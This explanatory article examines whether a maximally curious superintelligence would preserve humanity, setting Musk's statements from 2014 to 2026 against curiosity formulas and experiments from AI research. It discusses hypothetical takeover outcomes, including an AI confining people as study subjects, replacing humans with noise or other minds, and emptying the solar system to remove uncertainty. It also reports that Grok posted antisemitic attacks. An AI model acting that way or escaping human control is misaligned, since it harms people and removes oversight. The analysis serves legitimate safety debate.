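# Whether a maximally curious superintelligence would preserve or neglect humanity

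## What has been claimed about curious AI and human survival?

According to the curiosity argument, a superintelligent AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would keep humanity alive, because humans are among the most interesting things in it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made this argument in public since April 2023. He presents such curiosity as the best protection he can think of against an AI that might wipe people out. The proposal is unusual because it requires the AI only to find people interesting, not to love them, obey them or share their morals.

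A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Much of the worry about it concerns what it would want. Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help it reach other goals. A chess program's final goal is to win. Keeping its queen is an instrumental goal, so the program will sacrifice the queen whenever doing so wins the game. An AI would likewise give up anything it protects only for instrumental reasons if doing so better served its final goal.

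Alignment is the work of getting an AI to have the goals and behaviour that people intend. Many alignment proposals aim at an AI that cares about human welfare or accepts human correction. Musk proposes giving an AI the final goal of understanding, and expects it to preserve humanity as a means to that goal. In the pure case, a maximally curious AI has learning or understanding as its strongest final goal and no separate concern for people. Musk's remarks do not always describe the pure case, but it is the one that tests whether curiosity itself would protect humanity.

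### Musk's claim from 2014 to 2026

Musk worried about human survival long before he proposed curiosity as the answer. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with this tweet. In *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a set of interview extracts on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Musk says that Google cofounder Larry Page called him a speciesist for insisting that people should survive alongside machine minds. Musk says he then started OpenAI, his first remedy, as an open, non-profit counterweight to Google. He left its board in 2018.

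Elon Musk made the curiosity argument when he returned to the AI field. Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, interviewed him on 13 April 2023, and the network aired the interview the following Monday, Fortune (2023) reported. Musk announced a rival to ChatGPT with the working name TruthGPT. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quoted him as saying that an AI that set out to understand the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". He also raised two themes that he has returned to since. TheWrap quoted him as saying that the path to an AI dystopia is to "train an AI to be deceptive", and he drew a comparison with chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have chosen not to. UnHerd (2023) noted that he also raised the open question of whether humanity would control its own destiny.

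Musk launched xAI three months later, on Wednesday 12 July 2023, in a live audio session on Twitter. Sriram, Mehta and colleagues (2023) reported for Reuters that the company would not program morality into its AI and would try to make it "maximally curious". Musk called this the "best thing that I can come up with" for safety. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Launches Ambitious Artificial Intelligence Startup xAI to 'understand reality'*, on a Tesla fan site, has the longest extracts from that week's talks, including his two reasons for leaving morality out. The first is that someone would have to decide which morality to program. The second is that describing good conduct to a machine also implicitly describes bad conduct: "if you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi by inverting Luigi". Waluigi is Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games, and the fear is that an error or a clever user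 could flip the AI from good conduct to bad. Curiosity also has an opposite, but it is indifference rather than malice.

Musk gave the best-known version of the argument in a second session, on Friday 14 July. He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. The passage appears in Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, and in a transcript on Readwise, where he also describes truth-seeking as trying to reduce the gap between what one believes and what is true, while admitting that one may never close it.

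Musk did not claim that this made AI safe. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech*, reported that in November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the probability of AI going bad "is not 0%". At the launch of Grok 4, a version of xAI's chatbot, in July 2025, he said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported the remark alongside the news that Grok had just posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network.

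SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026. Musk describes SpaceX's purpose as carrying consciousness beyond Earth, and xAI's purpose is to understand the universe. In February 2026, he tried to derive the first purpose from the second in a conversation with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe cofounder John Collison on Collison's show, Cheeky Pint. He argued that understanding the universe requires existence, intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI with that mission should want more intelligence, of more kinds, lasting longer. It should also want humanity to expand, partly because a curious mind would like to know where humanity will go.

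Patel objected that understanding, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate aims, and asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms available. Musk replied, "But we're more interesting than rocks." Patel said rocks were the wrong comparison, because the AI could turn the same matter into something else, perhaps something more interesting than people. Musk then asked, "Eliminating humanity, how many robots would that get you?" He thought the number would be tiny and the robots nearly identical, while the AI would lose the information that humanity holds and would never see how humanity might have developed. This argument is better than the one about asteroids because it compares humans with what would replace them.

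Musk was blunter about control than he had been in 2023. He said that if machine intelligence comes to outweigh biological intelligence a million to one, people would be foolish to think they could keep control of it, but they can try to give it the right values. Patel asked whether that made Musk a doomer (someone who expects AI to end badly) whose best hope was that the AI would keep people around because they are interesting. Musk said he was trying to be realistic. He also hedged that hope, saying, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." He did not promise that Grok would keep to its mission, but said that making understanding fundamental to it was better than not trying.

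In later interviews in 2026, Musk's emphasis shifted to human consciousness and freedom. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that in July he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*, that superintelligent AI was inevitable, that he saw no point in trying to slow it, and that his real mission was to preserve human consciousness into the far future. On 1 December he was the guest on the first episode of God Coded, a podcast from the Jewish magazine *Tablet* hosted by Liel Leibovitz, according to Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026). He returned there to his comparison of humanity to a boot loader for AI. In the extracts translated by 虎嗅网, he still called understanding the universe the great purpose, but he meant the purpose of human life and the reason for people to enlarge consciousness and go into space. When Leibovitz asked whether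 the future of the United States was still worth discussing with superintelligence approaching, Musk said that people should hold on to freedom of action, thought and speech and reward by merit, and find a way to instil these values in AI. He also praised an idea he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, which was to give AI the objective of maximising the total freedom of action of all humans, so long as they do not harm one another.

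That last remark is hard to reconcile with Musk's position in July 2023, because an AI built to maximise human freedom has a morality that somebody chose and programmed into it. The shift had begun by February 2026, when Musk said he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. A curious AI should not need that instruction if curiosity were enough. He has also named truth, beauty and curiosity together as the qualities an AI should have. He made the claim about interest in almost the same words in 2023 and 2026, mentioning Mars and its rocks both times, but he has dropped the hope of control and begun to add values that concern people directly. Anyone reassured by his present position may be relying more on those added values than on curiosity.

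### The argument in steps

Musk makes the argument in conversation, and its parts lie scattered over several interviews. Put in order, they look like this:

1. The AI wants above all to understand the universe.
2. Humans are more interesting to it than whatever would replace them.
3. It learns most from humans who are alive and free.
4. Its interest in them lasts.
5. Therefore it preserves them.

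The words "above all" matter because an AI that was curious but wanted something else more would sacrifice people when that other goal conflicted with its curiosity. Musk is referring to xAI's mission statement, and he concedes that the AI may not follow it. Whether a developer can give a machine such a goal and make it last is an engineering question, separate from whether the goal would be a good one.

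"Interesting" has to mean interesting to the AI. An object is interesting to the extent that it rewards study by the standard of the agent studying it, and people have no special insight into the standards of a mind far beyond theirs. Musk's examples also mix the claim that an AI would preserve life with the claim that it would preserve humanity. In 2023 he contrasted Mars, where no life has been found, with Earth and its "vast complexity of life". That contrast is a reason to spare a biosphere and favours humans over asteroids, but it does not settle whether the AI would prefer an Earth with eight billion people to one with eight thousand people and much more forest.

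Musk says little about why a curious AI would want people to be alive and free. He comes closest when he tells Patel that eliminating humanity would be "much less interesting" than seeing it "grow and prosper". His reasoning seems to be that nobody knows how humanity will develop, so an AI that wants to find out must let people carry on. This would also support the claim that humanity would stay interesting, provided that a superintelligence could not predict how it will develop.

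Musk himself treats each step as less than certain. If, for illustration, each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 66 percent. These are not the odds of human survival, since people might survive for other reasons if a premise fails, but they give an idea of how likely each step must be for the whole argument to be reassuring. Musk's view of control raises the stakes further. If people could still correct the AI, they could notice its interest fading and respond, but if they cannot, the premises have to be true from the start and stay true.

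### What could become of people

Strictly, preserving humanity means only keeping living humans in existence, regardless of how many there are or how freely or well they live. Most people would want more than that from the argument. A curious AI could leave humanity in at least five different conditions.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What could lead a curious AI there |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | They live freely and well, with the AI as a friendly guardian | A thriving civilisation that makes its own choices teaches it most |
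| Reservation | They live on in a limited territory while the AI uses the rest | People interest it, though not enough to leave them everything |
| Captivity | They live under its control as subjects of study | It learns faster when it arranges what happens to them |
| Archive | Nobody lives; records, genomes or simulations remain | The stored information answers its questions as well as living people would |
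| Extinction through neglect | Nobody lives, though the AI never aimed to kill anyone | Other things interest it more, and its projects use up what people need |

Musk hopes humanity will flourish. On both *Cheeky Pint* and God Coded, he said the future he wants is closest to the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machine minds look after a free and comfortable human society. But some of his phrases fit outcomes short of flourishing equally well. On *Cheeky Pint* he wanted humans to be "along for the ride" and "at least there", and the second phrase would be true even if humans lived on a reservation.

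In 2023, the reporter Rachel Shin raised the possibility of captivity by recalling Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". In the story, a supercomputer has destroyed humanity except for five people, whom it torments endlessly for entertainment or revenge. The computer is still interested in them. Even if the five-step argument is correct, people could end up flourishing, on a reservation or in captivity, because all three count as preservation.

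Musk told Patel that eliminating humanity would lose the information associated with it. This gives the AI a reason to copy that information first, and a thorough archive would answer the objection. But it would not obviously answer his other objection, that the AI would no longer see how humanity develops, unless the AI could work that out from the records.

An AI could neglect humanity without being hostile to it, if its attention and building projects were directed elsewhere, just as people have driven species to extinction without hating them.

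### Humans as a backup

In the God Coded interview, Musk gives a different reason for keeping humans. According to 虎嗅网's translation, he says that digital intelligence may come to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but nobody can be sure how robust it is. He argues that humans are at least resilient and well adapted to Earth, so they should remain as a last line of safety for digital intelligence, even if technology greatly increases the power of their own brains. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* also reports that he defended keeping humanity as a safeguard against the weaknesses of digital systems.

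Musk himself argues that people should not disappear because they could serve as a backup. An AI could adopt this reason too, whether or not it was curious. Any AI with plans for the distant future has some use for a backup that would survive a software fault or solar storm that destroyed everything else. For a curious AI, keeping that backup is another instrumental goal because, as Musk told Patel, nothing can understand the universe without existing.

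An AI that keeps humans as a backup would also need different people from one that keeps them to study. Research subjects could be held captive, but people who are meant to restart the power stations after a collapse must understand them, be able to reach them and be willing to help. This counts against both confining people and keeping only an archive of them, so the backup argument supports human freedom more than the curiosity argument does. However, it weakens each time the machines become better at repairing themselves or spread their copies more widely, and an AI that could build a tougher backup would no longer need humans as one. Even an AI that did need them might need only a few well-equipped towns.

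### Who else has expected it, and who disputes it

The British scientist James Lovelock reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Novacene* (2019), he expected hyperintelligent electronic beings to live alongside humans and regard them somewhat as humans regard plants. He thought these beings would spare life mainly because they would need a cool planet as much as people do, and living things help keep it cool. This is closer to Musk's backup argument than to his curiosity argument, because the AI preserves life for its usefulness. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who pioneered artificial curiosity, connects AI's curiosity with an interest in life, but expects most curious AIs to turn to space.

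Doubts arose in the week xAI launched. Dazed pointed out that humans are extremely curious about the natural world and have still levelled rainforests and wiped out entire species. The example is fair up to a point, since those species were interesting enough to study. But humans are not maximally curious. They cleared the forests for timber, land and money, and a defender of Musk can reply that an AI that wanted knowledge above all would not have destroyed them for those things. Patel's objection is harder to answer this way, because he grants the AI all the curiosity Musk could ask for and points out that humans would still have competition. Deciding between Musk and Patel requires an account of what a curious machine would try to increase, which Musk's examples of rocks and humanity do not provide.

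## What would a maximally curious AI be trying to do?

Musk has never given curiosity a formula. AI researchers have written several since 1990, and an AI that followed one of them could treat people very differently from an AI that followed another. Most of the formulas belong to reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more. The reward usually comes from outside, like points in a game. Curiosity researchers add an intrinsic reward, which the program works out from its own predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

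reward = external reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much curiosity counts. Most researchers keep the external reward, because they want curiosity to make a program better at some task. For a maximally curious AI the external reward is missing, or β is so large that it hardly matters. Suppose for now that a developer could make such an AI want whatever its curiosity formula measures.

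### Four measures of curiosity

All four measures start with an agent that predicts what it will observe next. The simplest is surprise reward. If the agent gave probability p(x) to the thing it then observed, its reward is

surprise = −log₂ p(x)

which comes out in bits. Something the agent was sure of brings 0 bits, the fall of a fair coin brings 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 256 brings 8 bits. An agent with this goal goes looking for whatever it predicts worst. Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, worked on nearly the same principle, with a reward proportional to the size of the prediction error. In a later survey of his own work, Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, admits that this took an optimistic view of learning: it assumed that a predictor will improve wherever its errors are large.

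Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. For each hypothesis, take the agent's updated belief and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the updated belief and the earlier one, then add up the results:

information gain = Σ updated × log₂(updated ÷ earlier)

Mathematicians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated beliefs from the earlier ones. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, tosses it, and sees tails. It had given tails a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. Its probability that the coin is fair has risen from 1/2 to 1, so its information gain is 1 bit. Each later toss will bring another bit of surprise but no information gain, because the agent is already certain that the coin is fair. Schmidhuber dates his own version of this reward to 1995. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti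 later named it "Bayesian surprise", which is confusing because an agent that seeks it behaves quite differently from one that seeks surprise in the earlier sense.

Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

with both errors measured on the same data. Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, after he saw that an agent paid for its errors would concentrate on noise, or on anything else too hard for it to learn.

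His most general version is compression progress. An agent that predicts its observations well can also store them in fewer bits, much as Newton's law of gravity replaces a long list of falling apples with a short rule. Let C be the number of bits the agent needs to reproduce its whole history of observations. Then

compression progress = C with the old program − C with the new program

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting only while the observer is finding shorter descriptions of it. The observer is bored by a dark room, which it can already predict, and by white noise, which it can never learn to predict. What counts as noise depends on the observer. The digits of π look random to someone who only counts how often each digit occurs, yet a short program produces all of them. A superintelligence might therefore find patterns in what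 a weaker mind takes for noise. It might also drop a subject that it could still make progress on, because Schmidhuber's agent loses interest in anything that takes more effort to compress than the alternatives do.

Theorists have studied idealised versions of such agents, which they call knowledge-seeking agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an entropy-seeking agent, which wants improbable observations, from an information-seeking agent, which wants observations that change its beliefs. It notes that the two definitions coincide in a world without randomness. *AIXIjs* (2017) put a source of noise beside the starting point in a small simulated world. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

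### Static, a rock and a person

An example with invented numbers shows how far these measures disagree. Suppose an agent can look at a patch of static, a rock or a person as often as it likes. The static shows one of 256 equally likely shades at random, so each observation gives the agent 8 bits of surprise, however long it watches. The rock always looks the same and gives 0 bits. The person's next action gives 3.0 bits at first, as if the agent were guessing among eight equally likely actions. As the agent studies the person, the surprise falls to 1.2 bits, roughly a guess between two.

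| Bits per observation | Static | Rock | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise before study | 8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Surprise after study | 8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total learning progress | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

An agent that wants surprise will choose the static and never leave it. A thousand looks at the static yield 8,000 bits, while a thousand looks at the person yield at most 3,000. Once the agent knows the person well, each look at the static yields more than six times as many bits. Static is also easy to make. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar problem in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), published the week Musk explained his plan. He suggested that an AI whose curiosity rested on a measure of complexity might behave well in training and eventually want to replace humans with random noise. He called his scenario exaggerated, but suspected that most formal definitions of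 curiosity have some "curiosity-superstimulus" that people would find very boring.

An agent that wants learning progress gets no reward from the static, since 8 − 8 = 0, or from the rock, so it chooses the person. Suppose its error in predicting the person falls from 3.0 bits to 2.2, then 1.7, 1.4 and 1.2. Its rewards are the drops of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, which add up to 1.8. That total would be the same however quickly the agent learned, because it depends only on the first and last errors. The person still surprises the agent by 1.2 bits every time, but the agent can't reduce that error any further, so the person now gives it no more reward than the rock does.

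Compression progress produces the same preference, but with larger rewards. If the agent has a record of 1,000 observations of the person, a theory that shortens the encoding from 3.0 to 1.2 bits per observation saves 1,800 bits, minus the length of the theory itself. An AI with a long record of humanity would therefore gain more from a new insight into people than an AI that had just met them, though a longer record without a new insight brings no reward. Information gain is also limited. If the AI starts with a million equally likely theories of how a person works, it can expect to gain about 20 bits in total (log₂ of a million) by finding the right one.

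Musk's comparison with rocks holds at first on all of these measures. The measures give different results when people are compared with static, and on learning progress people lose their advantage over the rock once the agent has finished studying them. But real people change, invent things and have children, so an observer's predictions may fail again, leaving it more to learn. How long that could last against a superintelligence depends on its need for living humans. The example shows that the answer matters to some curious agents and not to others, because an agent that preferred static would not care how inventive people were.

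### The noisy television

Researchers call the attraction of static the noisy-TV problem. A curious agent rewarded for its prediction errors may stop exploring a maze to watch a television that changes channel at random. Hou and colleagues attribute this to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more data can reduce it, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. A reward for surprise counts both kinds equally. In the example above, all 8 bits of the static are aleatoric, while the person's 3.0 bits are 1.8 epistemic and 1.2 aleatoric.

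Moving leaves can trap a curious agent just as a television can. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes an agent that watches leaves move and cannot predict each pixel, so its error stays high and it remains curious about them even though they don't affect anything it does. The paper mentions learning progress as a possible solution, but says that nobody then knew a practical way to measure it.

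A year later, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by adding a television to a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though agents that trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the maze's goal consistently. The paper also points out that an agent can fall into the same trap when nothing around it is truly random, if a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the scene leaves it with prediction errors it cannot remove. A superintelligence would be able to predict many things that today's programs cannot, but the timing of a radioactive atom's decay would still be as unpredictable to it as the television was to these agents.

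Rewarding novelty instead of prediction error does not reliably solve the problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curiosity signal that would eventually stop rewarding an agent for watching a television that switches among a few preset pictures, but could keep it watching forever if the pictures were always new. The second television may be more worrying for humans, since a superintelligence could presumably generate new pictures with fewer resources than it would need to maintain a civilisation.

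### Whether curious agents watched lifelike things

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) tested whether learning progress would draw an agent towards living things, or at least towards simple imitations of them. The agent was a robot at the centre of a virtual room, able only to turn its head. Featureless coloured spheres were placed in four quadrants around it so that it could watch one kind of behaviour at a time. Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth, or wandered at random. Others behaved in a lifelike way. They visited objects one by one, chased each other, imitated each other, or played peekaboo by hiding when the robot stared at them. Each of these four lifelike behaviours had a regular version and a more random one.

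The robot had to learn to predict the spheres. Kim and colleagues gave it one of several curiosity rewards or, for comparison, had it turn at random. Their own reward, γ-Progress, compared the errors of the robot's current model with those of a slowly changing average of its past models. One room held a still sphere, a periodic one, a random one and a lifelike behaviour. A harsher room held three random spheres and a lifelike behaviour. The scores below show how well the robot predicted at the end, with turning at random scored as 1. "Fixed on noise" means that the robot in the harsher room gave lifelike spheres a clearly smaller share of its attention than a robot turning at random did.

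| Reward | Score, mixed room | Score, noisy room | Fixed on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (γ-Progress) | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 behaviours |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The robot rewarded for prediction error always fixed on noise and learned less than one that turned its head at random. The γ-Progress robot spent much more of its time looking at the lifelike spheres, without being told to. The robot using the cruder progress measure avoided the noise but usually didn't settle on anything in particular, because its old and new models were too alike to show much progress. Kim and colleagues also tracked the eyes of twelve adults as they watched real robot balls move in similar ways, and found that they too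 favoured the lifelike ones.

This is good evidence for a modest version of Musk's intuition. An agent that isn't built to care about living things can come to prefer watching them, provided that it wants to learn and not just to be surprised. But the lifelike spheres were also the only things in the room with complex behaviour that the robot could learn to predict. A clockwork toy of the same complexity might have done as well, and Patel's question to Musk was about this kind of competition. The robot also could not replace the spheres with anything more instructive, or poke them to see what they did. As we would expect from the invented numbers, its attention to the lifelike spheres rose early and then fell as it learned to predict them, which Kim and colleagues describe as "losing interest".

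A later experiment at Google DeepMind found no lasting preference for other agents. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) placed two agents on a circular track where each could bump into the other agent, a "shadow" that followed the other at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. All three felt the same on contact. The curiosity reward was highest when an agent made a confident prediction that turned out to be wrong. Early in training the agents briefly showed a strong preference for each other, but by the end they also spent time on objects and shadows. Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor has limits, so an agent can surprise itself even with a stationary object. Their reward is closer to surprise than to learning progress, so the result does not contradict Kim's.

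They then rewarded the agents for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing each other. This time the agents sought each other's company, because they needed a partner to collect these rewards and an object on a track cannot imitate anyone. The researchers had added this social drive, and it is not part of curiosity as Musk describes it.

### Learning progress in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since become better at measuring learning progress. Hou and colleagues train one network to predict the world and another to predict the first network's errors before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, so two of the measures above reach zero together, when there is nothing left to learn. In one test, an agent saw one picture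 of a digit that was always followed by the same picture, and another that was followed by a random one. Its reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps, whereas a rival method that tries to subtract the noise took about 400 and favoured the random pictures until then.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead rewards an agent with its current error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after all possible learning. In the worked example, this gives 8 − 8 = 0 for the static, and for the person 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 at the start and 0 at the end. Bhaskara and Wang tested this reward on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern, while each cell in the other half showed fresh noise at every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error soon spent all its time in the noisy half. It finished with an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells,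 compared with 2.35 for an agent that wandered at random. The agent with the new reward finished with an error of 1.86 and spent 70.9 percent of the last 5,000 steps among the learnable cells.

An agent rewarded for how much it improved after a single update did worse than random wandering, with an error of 2.94. Its goal was right in principle, but one update gives too noisy a measure of progress. A developer who wanted a curious AI would therefore need both the right formula and a reliable way to compute it. However, these tests used grids and games far simpler than human society.

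Versions of the same ideas now guide language models. *MAGELLAN* (2025) has a language-model agent estimate its own learning progress and use that estimate to choose its next goals. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses Bayesian surprise to search for scientific findings. A language model rates its belief in a hypothesis before and after it is given the evidence, and is rewarded for the change. In a human study, about two-thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised the participants. An AI may therefore find many of the same things interesting as people do, at least while most of its knowledge comes from human writing.

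That system was flawed because it measured surprise against fixed beliefs, so what the model had already found did not make related findings less surprising, as Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026) observe in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They updated the beliefs with each result and changed the search to avoid repetition, which raised the accumulated surprise by about 31 percent across five fields. An AI with the older design could go on finding the same fact about humans interesting, while one that updated its beliefs would count it once and look for something else.

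### Knowing everything and continuing to learn

The agents discussed so far want to learn. An AI could instead want to know everything, which means wanting as little uncertainty as possible to remain. An agent can reduce its uncertainty by finding things out or by getting rid of whatever it is uncertain about, so the difference between wanting to learn and wanting to know could decide whether anyone survives.

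Alexander imagines an AI that explores the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of. Its actual goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an AI can know every fact about an empty one. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he also describes a milder case, an AI that is curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, because children would only make the world more complicated.

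In the worked example, each of eight billion people leaves 1.2 bits of uncertainty at every observation, so humanity as a whole leaves 9.6 billion bits that no further study will reduce. An AI that wants to learn neither gains nor loses anything from this uncertainty, but one that wants to know has a standing reason to remove it, which it can do by confining or killing people.

Experiments have produced both kinds of behaviour on a small scale. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) put agents in a simulated building where coloured particles drifted about one room. Each agent could see only a small area around itself and could freeze any particle it found. Agents rewarded for making the world both known and unchanging found the particles and froze them. Agents rewarded for information gain also found the particles, but only watched them. In an arena from the video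 game *Doom*, where monsters approached an armed agent, the agents rewarded for a stable world shot the monsters. Agents rewarded only for being certain of the state of the arena also shot them, but less efficiently. The information-gain agents turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that stabilising agents might trap or destroy living things if deployed without safeguards, unless the agents judged that cooperation would reduce their uncertainty better. An agent can also avoid uncertainty without touching anything. When the same researchers tested the surprise-minimising method from *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), its agent often hid in the empty room next door, where no particles could surprise it. An AI that cared only about predicting what it saw might likewise look away from humanity, which would make it safer for people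 than an AI that wanted to be certain about the whole world.

The gentler agents in these experiments wanted to find out where the monsters were, not how monsters work. A moving monster always gives such an agent more to find out, so its interest need not fade. But a screen of static does too, since each new pattern is another fact about the state of the world, and by this measure static would again provide 8 bits of information per look. An AI that wants to understand how things work would not be drawn to the static, but its interest can end once it has learned how they work.

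A defender of Musk could fairly reply to the emptied solar system scenario that an AI that wanted to know the past, or the laws of nature, could not learn them by destroying things, and would lose evidence if it tried. This rules out hasty destruction, but the AI could still record everything it wants to know about the past and then make the future simple enough to predict. Musk's definition of truth-seeking, as reducing the gap between what one believes and what is true, allows this, because a powerful enough agent can change the world to match its beliefs as well as change its beliefs to match the world. When he told Patel that a curious mind would want to see where humanity goes, he was describing a different goal, which is to keep finding things out.

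An AI with that wish would be worse off if it emptied the solar system, because it needs a continuing supply of things it cannot yet predict but could learn to. It doesn't follow that humans would be the best supply, and the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they would not be. Hou and colleagues tested such an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which the player explores a large underground maze and rarely scores. The agent's curiosity reward gradually faded as it ran out of new places to see. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a part of the maze it had never visited, and the reward rose sharply again.

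## Are humans the most interesting thing it could have?

A curious AI would have plenty to learn from humanity, but that is not enough to support Musk's argument. An AI that wants to learn as much as possible will compare keeping humanity with everything else it could do with the same atoms, energy and time. Suppose that a year of studying humans yields 100 units of learning, a year of studying rocks yields 1, and a year of studying the best thing the AI could build from the same materials yields 110. The AI would then learn more by replacing humans, even though they are a hundred times as interesting as rocks.

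The example assumes that the AI has to choose between keeping humans and building the better thing. If it has plenty of other material, it can do both, and what matters then is how much more it would gain by using up the humans too. This is the point of Musk's question about how many more robots could be made by eliminating humanity. His own plans suggest the number is small. In the same interview, Musk imagined launching between one and ten billion tons of AI satellites from the Moon every year. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms weigh about 400 million tonnes, so their bodies would supply the launcher for five months at the lower rate and two weeks at the higher one. The planet they live on would supply far more. But even a small gain gives a maximiser a reason to act, unless it learns more from humans than it would from the same material in another form.

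### Robots that differ from one another

Musk expects that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots. When Patel asked why an AI would not find those more interesting than people, Musk answered that it needs "not just scale, but also scope", meaning variety as well as quantity. Most of the curiosity formulas support this answer. An agent that has a full description of one robot can describe a thousand identical ones by adding the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits. After studying the first robot, it learns almost nothing from the other 999.

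Patel replied that the AI could make "a million different varieties of robots". The conversation turned to control, and Musk did not explain why a million varieties would be less interesting than people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, made the same objection, asking why an AI that cares about difference wouldn't make its AIs different from each other. He thinks Musk keeps comparing humanity with trivial alternatives when he should be asking what the most interesting option would be. In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander had already asked whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people. He guessed that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI would want to try the lizard-people.

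An AI could learn from lizard-people it had invented, although a defender of Musk could say they would bore it because a designer learns nothing from its own designs. That objection holds only for simple machines. Designs complicated enough to develop can surprise their designers, as programmers find when they lose to chess programs they wrote. An AI could also set up starting conditions and let a population evolve, knowing no more about the result than anyone else.

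Variety gives the AI a reason to have humans somewhere in its collection. In Patel's version, they stay on Earth while the robots get their own star systems. But that reason weakens as the collection grows, because each new kind of mind resembles some of the others and leaves less that only humans could teach. The AI also might not value the parts of humanity that people value. Alexander imagines it finding that human fingerprints form in complex and unpredictable ways, while human food culture follows from a few taste receptors. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge.

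### The 2009 Singularity Summit dispute

Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky had argued about a more exact version of this question in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York on the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ran the conference under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, lists Schmidhuber's talk on its *Singularity Summit* page as "Compression progress: The algorithmic principle behind curiosity and creativity". According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal to give an AI. He expected it to lead the AI to do science, understand the universe and make art.

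In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that Schmidhuber argued in papers and interviews that AI would by default be fascinated by humans and protect them. By their account, he reasoned that simple explanations tend to be true and that people often find simple things beautiful, so an AI that looked for simple explanations of everything it saw would have a taste for both science and art. Humans would be its natural allies because they produce both.

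In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber argues that painters, composers and physicists all create or seek out data with a pattern that nobody has noticed yet, and enjoy the moment when the pattern becomes clear. A physicist designs an experiment to expose an unknown law, while a comedian joins two familiar ideas so that one short description covers both. Schmidhuber does not argue that an AI would keep humans, but his theory could support that claim, since anyone who makes something with a pattern that is new to the AI gives it a reward.

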